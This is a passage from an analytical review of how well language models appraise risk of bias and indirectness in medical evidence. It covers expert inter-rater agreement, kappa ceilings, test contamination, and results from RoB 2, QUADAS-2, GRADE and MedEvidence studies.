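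Other teams have reported better agreement, partly because they used different measures. In *Integrating pragmatic and implementation science randomized clinical trial approaches*, seven trained raters had kappas of only 0.25 to 0.37, but intraclass correlations of 0.77 to 0.87 for composite ratings. An intraclass correlation penalises a near miss less than a large disagreement, while ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* reports good to excellent agreement in eight domains across 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss. Agreement on setting was lower, which is a problem for testing judgements of transfer.

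Some reviewers using QUADAS-2 have misunderstood its question about applicability. *Understanding the Difference between Risk of Bias and Concerns Regarding Applicability*, a review by Rutjes, Lachi and colleagues that was still in progress in 2025, examined 123 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests that had each rated at least one study as a high concern for the applicability of its patients or its test. Many of the reasons were sound, such as that the study took place in the wrong setting, covered the wrong range of disease severity, or relied on examiners with different experience. But in a number of reviews, the reviewers had misunderstood applicability or explained too little to show whether they understood it.

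Holmes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) set out to count such mistakes in reviewers' ratings of how studies establish the true diagnosis, coding each stated reason as either a real applicability concern or bias recorded under the wrong heading. For example, a reviewer might record a high concern about applicability because the doctors who made the final diagnosis already knew the test result. That is a source of bias whichever patients the reader has in mind. If researchers checked a model's judgement against this rating, they would mark the model wrong for correctly classing the problem as bias.

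GRADE has a better record overall. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), students and members of the GRADE working group rated the certainty of evidence for 16 outcomes. With GRADE, reliability for two raters was 0.66 among the students and 0.72 among the members, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 when they rated by general impression. With four raters using GRADE, it was about 0.8. As with PRECIS-2, reaching a consensus in pairs did not improve reliability. Pooling several independent ratings may therefore give a better reference standard than having two people talk until they agree.

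These figures are for overall certainty, however, and raters can agree on that while disagreeing about indirectness. *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) split GRADE into narrower questions, which two reviewers answered independently for each of 29 meta-analyses. The reviewers agreed perfectly on whether the outcome was a surrogate, but their agreement was below chance on whether the studies' populations and interventions matched the target. Meader and colleagues suggest that the target was sometimes unclear, and note that the reviewers worked alone, without a specialist to consult. They report only kappas for these items, and kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree if most of their answers are the same, which might also explain part of the result.

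A good score for indirectness can hide poor agreement about populations and interventions. In a follow-up, *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (2015), Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues fed the checklist answers into a statistical model that produced the GRADE ratings. Kappa for indirectness was 0.69, even though the raters had hardly agreed about populations or interventions, because the statistical model gave the most weight to surrogate outcomes. A language model could likewise get a respectable score on indirectness by identifying surrogate outcomes without assessing whether the patients match.

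Agreement also varies between reviews. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues report on two reviewers who graded the evidence in two systematic reviews. In the first, the reviewers agreed about directness for only 41% of 51 outcomes, because one of them rated every outcome as direct. In the second, they agreed on all 24. A test based on the first review would therefore give a very different idea of how well people do than a test based on the second.

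### What low agreement does to a model's score

Suppose a question has two equally common answers, each expert is right with probability $p$, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which works out to a kappa of $(2p-1)^2$. A model that is always right agrees with an expert with probability $p$, for a kappa of $2p-1$. So the perfect model's kappa is the square root of the experts' own:

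$$\kappa_{\text{perfect model}} = \sqrt{\kappa_{\text{between experts}}}$$

| Human ratings | Kappa between people | Kappa of a perfect model against one of them |
|---|---|---|
| RoB 2, overall | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| PRECIS-2, best domain | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| RoB 2, overall, with written instructions | 0.42 | 0.65 |

These ceilings are rough because RoB 2 has three ratings and PRECIS-2 has five, but they show why "below expert level" is hard to interpret. On the RoB 2 figures in the first row, a flawless model would score only 0.40, usually labelled "fair", and a model as good as the experts would score 0.16. A model that scored 0.60 against one of these raters would probably be reproducing some of that rater's mistakes.

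Disagreeing with people doesn't show that the model is right, because a model that guesses at random also disagrees with them. Random guessing gives a kappa of 0, which is hard to distinguish from 0.16 with two raters and 70 trials, since the margin of error on a kappa that low is about 0.23 either way. Researchers should at least score another person against the same standard on the same trials, so that readers can compare that person with the model. This comparison wouldn't show whether the model and the people share a blind spot.

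### Checking against what happened later

A model's judgement can be checked against a later result in the target setting, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about transfer. Development economics has enough repeated trials of similar programmes to try this on a large scale. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used data collected through AidGrade, a non-profit research organisation she had founded. According to *Generalisability*, an online chapter that summarises the paper, the data comprised 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, inferring one study's effect from another similar study gave the right sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Naive predictions of the effect's size were off by about 249%.

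Some of this error would occur even if every effect transferred perfectly. Suppose a programme raises test scores by exactly 0.10 standard deviations everywhere, and every study estimates that effect with a standard error of 0.08. Two such studies would report effects of the same sign only 81% of the time, and their estimates would differ by about 0.09 on average, nearly as much as the effect itself.

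Percentage errors are also sensitive to what one divides by. The AI tutoring effects in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differed by about 0.20 standard deviations, which is 77% of the first effect and 330% of the second. In slides on the paper, Vivalt compares several measures of how much effects vary. One is $\tau/\mu$, the standard deviation of the true effects divided by their mean, which becomes enormous when the mean is near zero. Another is the share of the variation that sampling error does not explain:

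$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the sampling error. If the studies are large enough, $I^2$ gets close to 1 even when the true effects hardly differ.

Economists disagree about what Vivalt's results imply. *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, an online discussion, records that Rachel Glennerster, another development economist, considers generalisability much less of a problem and is not convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it. Vivalt replied there that she was reluctant to sum up her findings in one number and preferred to look at $\tau^2$, the variation that remains unexplained.

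Some of the variation is predictable. Vivalt found that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced it, and that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after controlling for sample size. A rater who noticed that a charity had run the trial but a ministry would run the programme would have a reason to expect a smaller effect. An outcome-based test could reward this knowledge, whereas a test against human ratings would reward it only if the raters had thought of it.

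A prediction can also fail because the original estimate was too high. *Generalisability* quotes DellaVigna and Linos (2022), who compared trials of "nudges", small changes in how organisations present a choice. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American government units. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. A model that predicted a small effect in the government trials might have done so by assessing the new setting, or just by discounting published results in general.

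Researchers can also check human ratings against later evidence. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015) reconstructed 160 earlier states of the evidence from 37 Cochrane reports with outcomes graded as high certainty. Professional reviewers graded these earlier states with an American version of GRADE, and the investigators checked whether each estimate stayed stable as further studies came in. Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. At least 54% of the estimates with the lowest grade stayed stable, while the experts had expected at most 33%.

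The reviewers agreed moderately on the grades (0.56), but the grades separated stable from unstable estimates barely better than chance, scoring 0.56 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was unusual because all the evidence eventually earned a high grade, which probably made the early, low-graded estimates look better than they normally would. An estimate that stays stable as studies accumulate may still fail to transfer to a population that none of those studies included.

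The main drawback of checking a judgement of transfer against outcomes is that researchers have rarely run the trial in the target setting. Even when they have, a single result is weak evidence of how good the prediction was, because a well-calibrated forecaster who is 80% sure will still be wrong one time in five. Researchers therefore need many cases, with predictions stated as probabilities or ranges that they can score.

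### When the answers leak into the test

Any reference standard loses its value if information about the answers reaches the model before the test, a problem known as *contamination*. This can happen while researchers are setting up the model. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 40 trials, and each prompt's true accuracy is 70%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 83% by luck. On 40 new trials, it would score about 70%. Researchers can prevent this by locking the test set, which means choosing the test cases in advance and not using them until the prompt is final.

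*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 studies containing 440 evaluations of language models on review tasks such as screening, data extraction and quality assessment. Researchers reported locking the test set before optimising the prompt in only one of the 440 evaluations. On a scale from 0 to 1, completeness of reporting averaged 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the study protocol. In nearly half of the evaluations, researchers claimed the model was ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

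Some researchers may have taken precautions without describing them in these terms. For instance, Huang and colleagues developed their prompt on six trials and used 40 others for scoring. The figures from Lai and colleagues therefore mean that readers usually can't rule out that a published score is inflated, but they don't show that most are.

Answers can also leak through the model's training data. Cochrane reviews are online, and a model trained on one may reproduce its ratings instead of working them out. The reviews Huang and colleagues used were all available by October 2023, months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. But the model matched the trained reviewers' new ratings more often than the published ones, which suggests its score didn't come mainly from memorized ratings.

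Training data is a more serious problem for outcome-based tests, because a model that has read the later study can recall the result instead of predicting it. Researchers can avoid this by using results published after the model's training ended and cutting off its access to the web. To test a model on the AI tutors, they would need one whose training data ended before August 2026, when Oreopoulos and Low published the Tennessee result.

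## How well do models judge whether a study is biased?

Researchers have tested language models on judging risk of bias more than on any other appraisal skill, partly because published reviews contain thousands of ratings to compare with the models' answers. Scores range from barely above chance to almost perfect. The assessment tool, the choice of studies and the reference standard seem to explain more of that range than the choice of model does.

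In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude rated 30 trials, and 84.5% and 89.5% of their ratings, respectively, matched those of three experts. The models used a modified version of the tool Cochrane used before RoB 2, which relies more than RoB 2 does on details that a report states outright. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025), Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues had Claude 2 apply RoB 2 itself to 100 trials from Cochrane reviews. Its overall rating matched the published one for only 41% of trials, and its highest agreement in any domain was 71%, for outcome measurement. Claude 3 did not do substantially better.

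### Randomised trials

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT-o3 the full text of 50 trials, one from each of 50 meta-analyses. They compared its RoB 2 ratings with those of the original reviewers and with the consensus of their own three-person panel, which had seen neither the model's ratings nor the reviewers'. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. The median kappa across the five domains and the overall rating was 0.33 with the panel and 0.14 with the original reviewers. For the overall rating alone, kappa was 0.23 with the panel and 0.14 with the original reviewers.

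The original reviewers and the panel also agreed poorly with each other on the overall rating (0.36), so these kappas are hard to interpret. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) raises the same problem about the Claude 2 test. The counts are more informative. The panel rated 11 of the 50 trials as high risk. ChatGPT-o3 and the original reviewers each found 5 of them, but ChatGPT-o3 raised 12 false alarms, compared with 1 from the reviewers. ChatGPT-o3 matched the panel's overall rating for 46% of trials, while rating every trial "some concerns" would have matched it for 48%.

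*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered test of ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3. With Cochrane's original tool, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on 100 trials. With RoB 2, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 on 100 other trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Nyrhi and colleagues point out that trained people often do little better on RoB 2. The models' ratings were also inconsistent between sessions. When a second investigator repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, kappa between the two rounds was 0.34 to 0.52.

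Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest RoB 2 kappa in that test but identified only 5% of the high-risk trials. ChatGPT o3 identified 55% of them despite having the lowest kappa, so it would have been more useful to a reviewer who wanted help spotting badly flawed trials.

Percentage agreement can also mislead when most of the ratings are the same. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini-high rate 29 trials twice, and counted "some concerns" and "high risk" as one category. The model's domain ratings matched Cochrane's 74.5% of the time on average. But Cochrane's reviewers had rated 79% of the domains "low risk", so a model that always gave that rating would have scored higher.

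The best result by far comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), which tested three OpenAI models on 97 trials from a single Cochrane review of programmes to prevent mental disorders. GPT-5's weighted kappa on the overall rating was 0.78.

| Who rated the trials with RoB 2 | Trials | Compared with | Kappa, overall rating |
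|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Eisele-Metzger and colleagues) | 100 | Cochrane reviews | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT-o3 (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | New panel | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT-o3 (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | Original reviewers | 0.14 |
| Four models (Nyrhi and colleagues) | 100 | Published meta-analyses | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| GPT-5 (Liang and colleagues) | 97 | One Cochrane review | 0.78 |
| People: original reviewers (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | New panel | 0.36 |

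Nyrhi and colleagues used an unweighted kappa, which may account for part of the gap between their figures and the others.

GPT-5's score probably isn't explained entirely by its being newer than the other models in the table. When Liang and colleagues reduced the overall rating to two categories, the much older GPT-3.5 matched the reviewers 97% of the time, which suggests that these ratings were easy to predict. One team had rated every trial, presumably by the same conventions. The overall rating also depends mainly on the worst domain, so a model can get it right while making mistakes in other domains. GPT-5's kappa for outcome measurement, for example, was only 0.31. The review also came out in 2023, before GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included the reviewers' ratings.

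Liang and colleagues also checked whether the trial reports supported what the models wrote. For each answer, a search program retrieved five passages from the report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer and its explanation. GPT-5 found support for only 60% to 65% of the answers, depending on which model wrote them. The true figure may be higher. Support rose as the program retrieved more passages, so it had probably missed some evidence. But at least some ratings that matched the reviewers' came with explanations that a reader could not have traced to the report.

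Simpler tools may be easier for models to apply. ROBUST-RCT (2025) has six core items, each with a factual step followed by a judgement. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' judgements of nine trials with the consensus of three medical students. Agreement ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are AC2, a weighted version of AC1, so they can't be compared directly with the kappas above.

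### Studies without randomisation

In an early test, *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews*, by Hasan, Saadi and colleagues, applied GPT-4 to ROBINS-I and found that it agreed with human reviewers 61% of the time. A Mayo Clinic team that included Wang, Murad and Rajjo returned to the problem in 2026, testing three much newer models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini-3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6) on 171 studies.

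GPT agreed with the human reviewers on the overall rating for just 23.0% of studies and Gemini for 40.0%, although the design should have favoured the models. Two human teams had rated every study, and the investigators kept only the ratings on which both teams agreed, which were presumably the clearer cases. Each model then rated each study twice, and the investigators scored it only where its two answers matched. Getting the same answer twice from a model is little reassurance that the answer is right. Claude was the most consistent, repeating its answer 79.5% to 98.0% of the time depending on the domain, but it agreed poorly with the reviewers (14.4% to 68.5%).

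The figures are not strong evidence that models got worse after GPT-4, because the two tests used different studies. The AC1 values that Wang and colleagues report are also odd. For Gemini's overall rating, they give an AC1 of 0.672 and raw agreement of 40.0%, but an unweighted AC1 cannot exceed raw agreement. They may have used a weighted version, which gives credit for near misses. If so, many of Gemini's errors were small.

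In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) made the task easier in another way, by giving the model passages that two reviewers had already copied out as relevant to each question. The model only had to judge them. The passages came from 128 observational studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and the questions came from a tool called the Navigation Guide. GPT-5-mini still matched the reviewers' consensus for only 64.5% of ratings. The consensus was "low risk" for 924 of 1,007 ratings, so always giving that answer would have matched 92%.

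Finding the relevant text doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. When GPT-5-mini chose its own passages from the full papers, its ratings matched the consensus slightly more often (74.4%). Lai, Lin and Liu reached a similar conclusion about randomised trials, where o3-mini-high had extracted the same facts as the Cochrane reviewers in 55 of its 74 disagreements with them.

Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on questions about the study population. In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (2025), three models had overall accuracy between 80.8% and 83.3% on 30 studies. But sensitivity on the item about population selection was 0.92 for Moonshot-v1-128k and 0.55 for ChatGPT-4o.

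### Are the models too strict?

When models and human reviewers disagree, the model is usually stricter. ChatGPT-o3 rated 34% of the trials in the test by Gandhi and colleagues as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the consensus in 32.6% of the Navigation Guide ratings and more lenient in 2.9%. *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested GPT-5 nano paired with GPT-5 mini on 100 trials, using Cochrane's original tool. Kappa was 0.60 for random sequence generation but only 0.11 for incomplete outcome data. Of the trials that reviewers rated "low risk" for incomplete outcome data, the models gave the same rating to just 19%.

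Missing information is the usual cause of disagreement between models and reviewers. Adam and colleagues attribute an average of 40% of conflicts to models marking a study down for something it didn't report. The reviewers tended to assume the methods were acceptable or to treat the missing information as neutral.

This strictness may come partly from the instructions. Gandhi and colleagues told ChatGPT-o3 to rely strictly on reported information and not to speculate. They suspect that this discouraged it from searching the web for trial registrations, which their human panel did look up. The models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues failed to retrieve public protocols even when they were asked to and had correctly identified the registration numbers. But access to protocols can't be the whole problem, because ChatGPT o3's kappa on the overall rating stayed at about 0.05 when Nyrhi and colleagues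 filled in the reviewers' rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was unavailable.

Models may seem strict partly because human reviewers are lenient. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that review authors have an incentive to rate trials as low risk because it makes their conclusions look firmer. Adam and colleagues had a subject expert re-examine the 85 ratings where GPT-5-mini and the reviewers disagreed about whether the risk was low or high. The expert sided with the reviewers 40 times and with GPT-5-mini 26 times, and settled on something in between 19 times. The expert knew which explanation came from the model, which could have biased the result in either direction. Still, a model that is right in nearly a third of such disagreements is worth consulting as a check on human reviewers, even if its ratings are too unreliable to use alone.

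Models are sometimes no stricter than people. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had four models appraise 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. The two Gemini models too readily accepted that a paper had met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Three experts had also appraised each paper, and GPT-5's answers to the structured questions were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But all four models had persistent trouble appraising methods and spotting contradictions within a paper.

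### Kinds of reasoning error

The most detailed list of models' mistakes comes from *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025). Four models (ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3) answered the 11 signalling questions in the QUADAS 2 tool for each of ten recent studies. Human experts marked an answer correct only if its reasoning was also sound. On average, 73% of answers were correct, with individual models ranging from 67% to 77%. Ten studies are too few to rank the models, and all four models are now old, but the errors are specific enough to look for in newer models.

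| Error | What a model did | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a word | Accepted a "standardized clinical history" as an accurate way to diagnose the disease | A standardised procedure can still be inaccurate |
| Trusting a label | Took "cross-sectional" to mean that patients had both tests close together | The gap can be long enough for the disease to progress |
| Reading silence as evidence | Concluded that there were no exclusions because the report mentioned none | The investigators may not have reported them |
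| Reversing the blinding | Learned that whoever made the diagnosis didn't know the test result, and inferred that whoever ran the test didn't know the diagnosis | One does not imply the other |
| Ignoring the order of events | Worried that the diagnosis had influenced a test done earlier | The diagnosis did not exist yet |
| Mistaking popularity for accuracy | Treated a method as the best available because it was widely used or in a guideline | Guidelines may favour a method because it is less invasive |
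| Mistaking agreement for accuracy | Trusted a method because examiners' readings were consistent | Readings can be consistently wrong |

The models made opposite errors when reports left out information. Sometimes a model assumed that investigators had not used a method because they didn't describe it. At other times, a model didn't notice that a report never gave the interval between two tests, and rated the risk of bias as low when it should have been unclear.

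The results of Lai, Lin and Liu also show sensitivity to wording. Investigators conceal allocation by keeping recruiters from knowing which treatment the next participant will get. If a report lacked the phrase "allocation concealment", o3-mini-high tended to answer "some concerns", whereas Cochrane's reviewers inferred concealment from a phrase such as "centralized randomization".

Some of the errors with QUADAS-2 came from a lack of knowledge about how doctors work. One model labeled a sample unrepresentative because it consisted of patients suspected of having the disease, but those are the people on whom doctors use a diagnostic test. Models also failed to flag a problem when investigators had discarded poor-quality images. A clinic can't see only patients who produce clear images, so the published accuracy would overstate the test's accuracy in routine use.

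### Why a good score would reveal little about transfer

Both mistakes involve comparing the study with the circumstances in which someone would use its result. QUADAS-2 has separate ratings for this, called applicability, but the test covered only risk of bias. The ten studies came from a literature search rather than a review, so there was no review question to rate their applicability against.

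Most questions about bias can be answered from the study report, and the test in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) relies on this. The model receives a numbered list of sentences from the report, picks the ones that answer a question about bias, and then gives a rating. This format wouldn't work for a question about transfer, because none of the sentences would describe the target population.

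Larger test sets have the same limitation. According to *G3PO* (2026), one called RoBBR contains 906 items from Cochrane reviews and 2,489 from other reviews. Each item includes the full paper, a type of bias and a PICO, and the model chooses between low, high and unclear risk. Changing the population in the PICO from adults to children would not change the correct answer about how the investigators randomised the adults, but it might change the answer about transfer. A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever comparing the paper with a target population.

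Low scores are somewhat more informative, especially on questions that require knowledge from outside the report. With QUADAS-2, the models did best on flow and timing (81%) and worse on patient selection (66%) and the method of establishing the true diagnosis (64%). GPT-5-mini's worst domain in the Navigation Guide was selection bias, which concerns whether the study groups represent the populations they came from. It matched the consensus on selection bias for only 28% of studies, compared with 90% for how investigators had measured the outcomes. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because o3-mini-high did worst on randomisation, which reviewers can usually judge from the paper and its protocol.

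Models' tendency to treat missing information as a flaw could do more harm when they judge transfer than when they judge bias, because no report describes every characteristic of its participants. For example, a model might lower the certainty of the evidence because a trial didn't report ethnic background, although GRADE raters usually shouldn't lower it even when they know that the trial's participants differ in ethnic background from the target population.

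## How well do models rate indirectness and certainty in a body of evidence?

Researchers have tested models on GRADE less often than on risk of bias. Several of the systems they tested either ignore indirectness, the GRADE domain closest to transfer, or leave it for people to rate.

An early system, EvidenceGRADEr, attempted this. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, 2023) trained it on 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews, each body being everything a review found about one outcome of one comparison. The system predicted which of the five GRADE reasons for lowering certainty the reviewers had given. It used SciBERT, a language model far weaker than those in today's assistants, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

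Šuster and colleagues scored each reason with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's flags that the reviewers had also raised) with recall $R$ (the share of the reviewers' flags that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 was 0.75 for imprecision (precision 0.66, recall 0.86) and 0.41 for indirectness. The third column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the F1 of a program that always raises the flag.

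| Reason for lowering certainty | How often reviewers gave it | F1 of always raising it | F1 of EvidenceGRADEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The F1 score for imprecision looks good mainly because reviewers gave that reason so often. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the system's kappa was about 0.33 for imprecision and between 0.3 and 0.4 for indirectness. The gap between the two F1 scores therefore reflects how rare indirectness is more than how well the system judged it.

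A bigger problem is that the system may have judged indirectness by picking up traces of the reviewers' own verdict. Its inputs included the review's abstract, plain-language summary and authors' conclusions, which reviewers usually finish after grading the evidence. Without that text, F1 for indirectness fell to 0.24, not far above the 0.19 of the program that always raises the flag. F1 for imprecision barely changed, because the system still had the number of participants and the confidence interval.

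The system probably had so much trouble partly because it had few examples to learn from. Reviewers had lowered certainty for indirectness in only 1,388 cases. When Šuster and colleagues trained it on their main dataset alone, F1 was 0.11, below the 0.17 of random guessing. It rose to 0.41 only after they added cases for which they had recovered only some of the reviewers' reasons.

The system also had no clear statement of the target question. It received the outcome as a separate input, but the population, intervention and comparator appeared only in the review's prose. Šuster and colleagues note that the link to the exact PICO is lost or hard to extract there. Adding data on the individual studies hardly helped with indirectness (from 0.28 to 0.30 on a smaller set of cases). Those data covered the studies' methods and risk of bias, but judging a mismatch also requires knowing who took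 part.

### Who compares the studies with the question?

*Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a scoping review whose search ended in February 2025, found 12 tools, half of which were still experimental and needed human oversight. The GRADE Working Group has since begun developing its own tool, called GRADErater. When a newer system reports a high score for certainty, it is worth checking who or what judged how well the studies matched the question.

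URSE, a program that rates certainty with an adaptation of GRADE, does not assess indirectness. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested it on 115 Cochrane reviews, and URSE's overall ratings matched the reviewers' 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. The paper reports scores for four components: the number of participants, risk of bias, the $I^2$ statistic for how much the studies disagree, and the quality of the review's own methods. None of these measures how well the studies match the question, so URSE would give the same trials the same rating whether the question was about adults or children. A kappa of 0.44 is a reasonable result for a program that leaves indirectness out, and it is possible because reviewers so rarely lower certainty for that reason.

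In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) had two human reviewers independently rate the indirectness of every study in two network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. After the reviewers settled their differences, a set of rules turned the ratings of individual studies into ratings for 374 comparisons between treatments. These ratings agreed with the reviewers' final judgement 99% to 100% of the time for each domain and 96% or more for overall certainty.

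These figures are weak evidence of whether a machine can judge indirectness. Of the 374 comparisons, 292 had only one study, so the rule for indirectness had nothing to combine in those cases. The reviewers also saw the suggested rating before they confirmed or changed it, which probably raised agreement. The method works well for sparing reviewers from repeating a judgement they have already made.

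*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real test. It describes a system that helps experts write and update clinical guidelines. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 rate indirectness in parallel, each against the PICO of the guideline question. If their certainty ratings differ, a third component alerts a human expert, who decides. Lin and colleagues compared the results on 12 questions about eye disease with the published ratings of NICE, which writes England's national guidelines.

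| GRADE domain | Agreement with NICE | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 82.8% | 79.6% to 86.8% |
| Inconsistency | 88.8% | 83.5% to 94.1% |
| Indirectness | 90.2% | 85.5% to 94.3% |
| Imprecision | 92.2% | 87.9% to 96.4% |
| Overall certainty | 86.1% | 81.4% to 91.0% |

The team that scored 90.2% on indirectness included a specialist with more than ten years' experience. When Lin and colleagues removed the specialist and the second model, leaving GPT-4.1 alone, agreement fell from 86.1% to 68.8% on overall certainty and from 82.8% to 69.5% on risk of bias.

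The 90.2% agreement is also hard to judge without knowing how often NICE lowered certainty for indirectness. If it did so as rarely as the Cochrane reviewers in the 2023 dataset, a program that always answered "no concern" would match about 90% of the ratings. Guideline panels probably find indirectness more often than systematic reviewers do, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show whether GUIDE found the serious mismatches.

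The NICE ratings may also have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues ran GUIDE on six questions from guidelines published after both models were released, and its recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's on all six. But GUIDE had selected a slightly different set of studies for these questions, which limited direct comparison of its certainty ratings with NICE's. The best evidence on indirectness therefore still comes from the older guidelines.

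Lin and colleagues then used GUIDE for a live update of NICE's advice on lenses for cataract patients who want to see well both near and far. The two models produced 291 GRADE ratings and differed on only six, all of them about indirectness. Their ratings for imprecision and inconsistency always matched, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the more objective, numerical criteria for those domains. Two cataract specialists settled the disputed ratings, which required an understanding of the clinical context. A separate team that worked without GUIDE gave broadly similar ratings for similar reasons. This is encouraging, but the update covered only one question in one specialty.

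The two models disagreed on six of 291 ratings, which could mean that they are nearly always right or that they tend to make the same mistakes. GUIDE's data extraction errors are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. On the 12 eye questions, every extraction error was a number the system had left out, and the system raised no alert because it flags only differences between the two models. On 20 questions from other specialties, omissions produced an error rate of 18.9%. A mismatch that both models missed would also raise no alert, so it would go undetected unless an expert happened to look at that rating.

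### When models get the studies and have to reach the conclusion

In 2025, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues asked a simpler question in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They gave 24 models the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used, as full text where it was freely available and as abstracts otherwise. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments. The model can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same under the first treatment, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient.

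The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Every model got the same 53 questions wrong. No model reached 60% even on the questions with a single source, so conflicts between studies can't be the only difficulty. All 24 models are now old, so the pattern of their errors is more useful than their scores.

The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty that the reviewers had assigned to the evidence. Polzak and colleagues see this as a lack of scepticism towards weak evidence, but the explanation may be narrower. The models almost never chose "uncertain effect", which is correct mostly when certainty is low, and often chose "no difference" instead. A model that did this would do badly on low-certainty evidence even if it appraised the studies well. For a doctor, the consequence is much the same under either explanation,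 because an uncertain effect and no difference call for different decisions.

Accuracy also depended on whether the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' answer, and on 41% of those where none did. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to decide which answer each study pointed to. The second group therefore contains only questions the model had already answered incorrectly from each study alone.

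They also tried a longer prompt, with instructions to summarise each study's design, size and patients and to grade the study against a table of study types. Accuracy still rose with certainty, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%. However, the table ranked study designs, placing randomised trials above cohort studies, for example, and the prompt included no instruction to check whether the patients or the outcome matched the question.

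One question that every model got wrong involved that kind of mismatch. It asked whether daily testing of pupils who had been in contact with covid-19 led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation, counting every infection that a PCR test could detect. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on infections with symptoms, a narrower outcome than the one in the question. The reviewers had judged the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. On another question, about lymphocysts (pockets of fluid that can form after surgery), DeepSeek V3 called free fluid in the abdomen a proxy for lymphocysts, then counted it as conflicting evidence without discussing how good a proxy it was. Polzak and colleagues attribute that error to the model's failure to combine the two studies.

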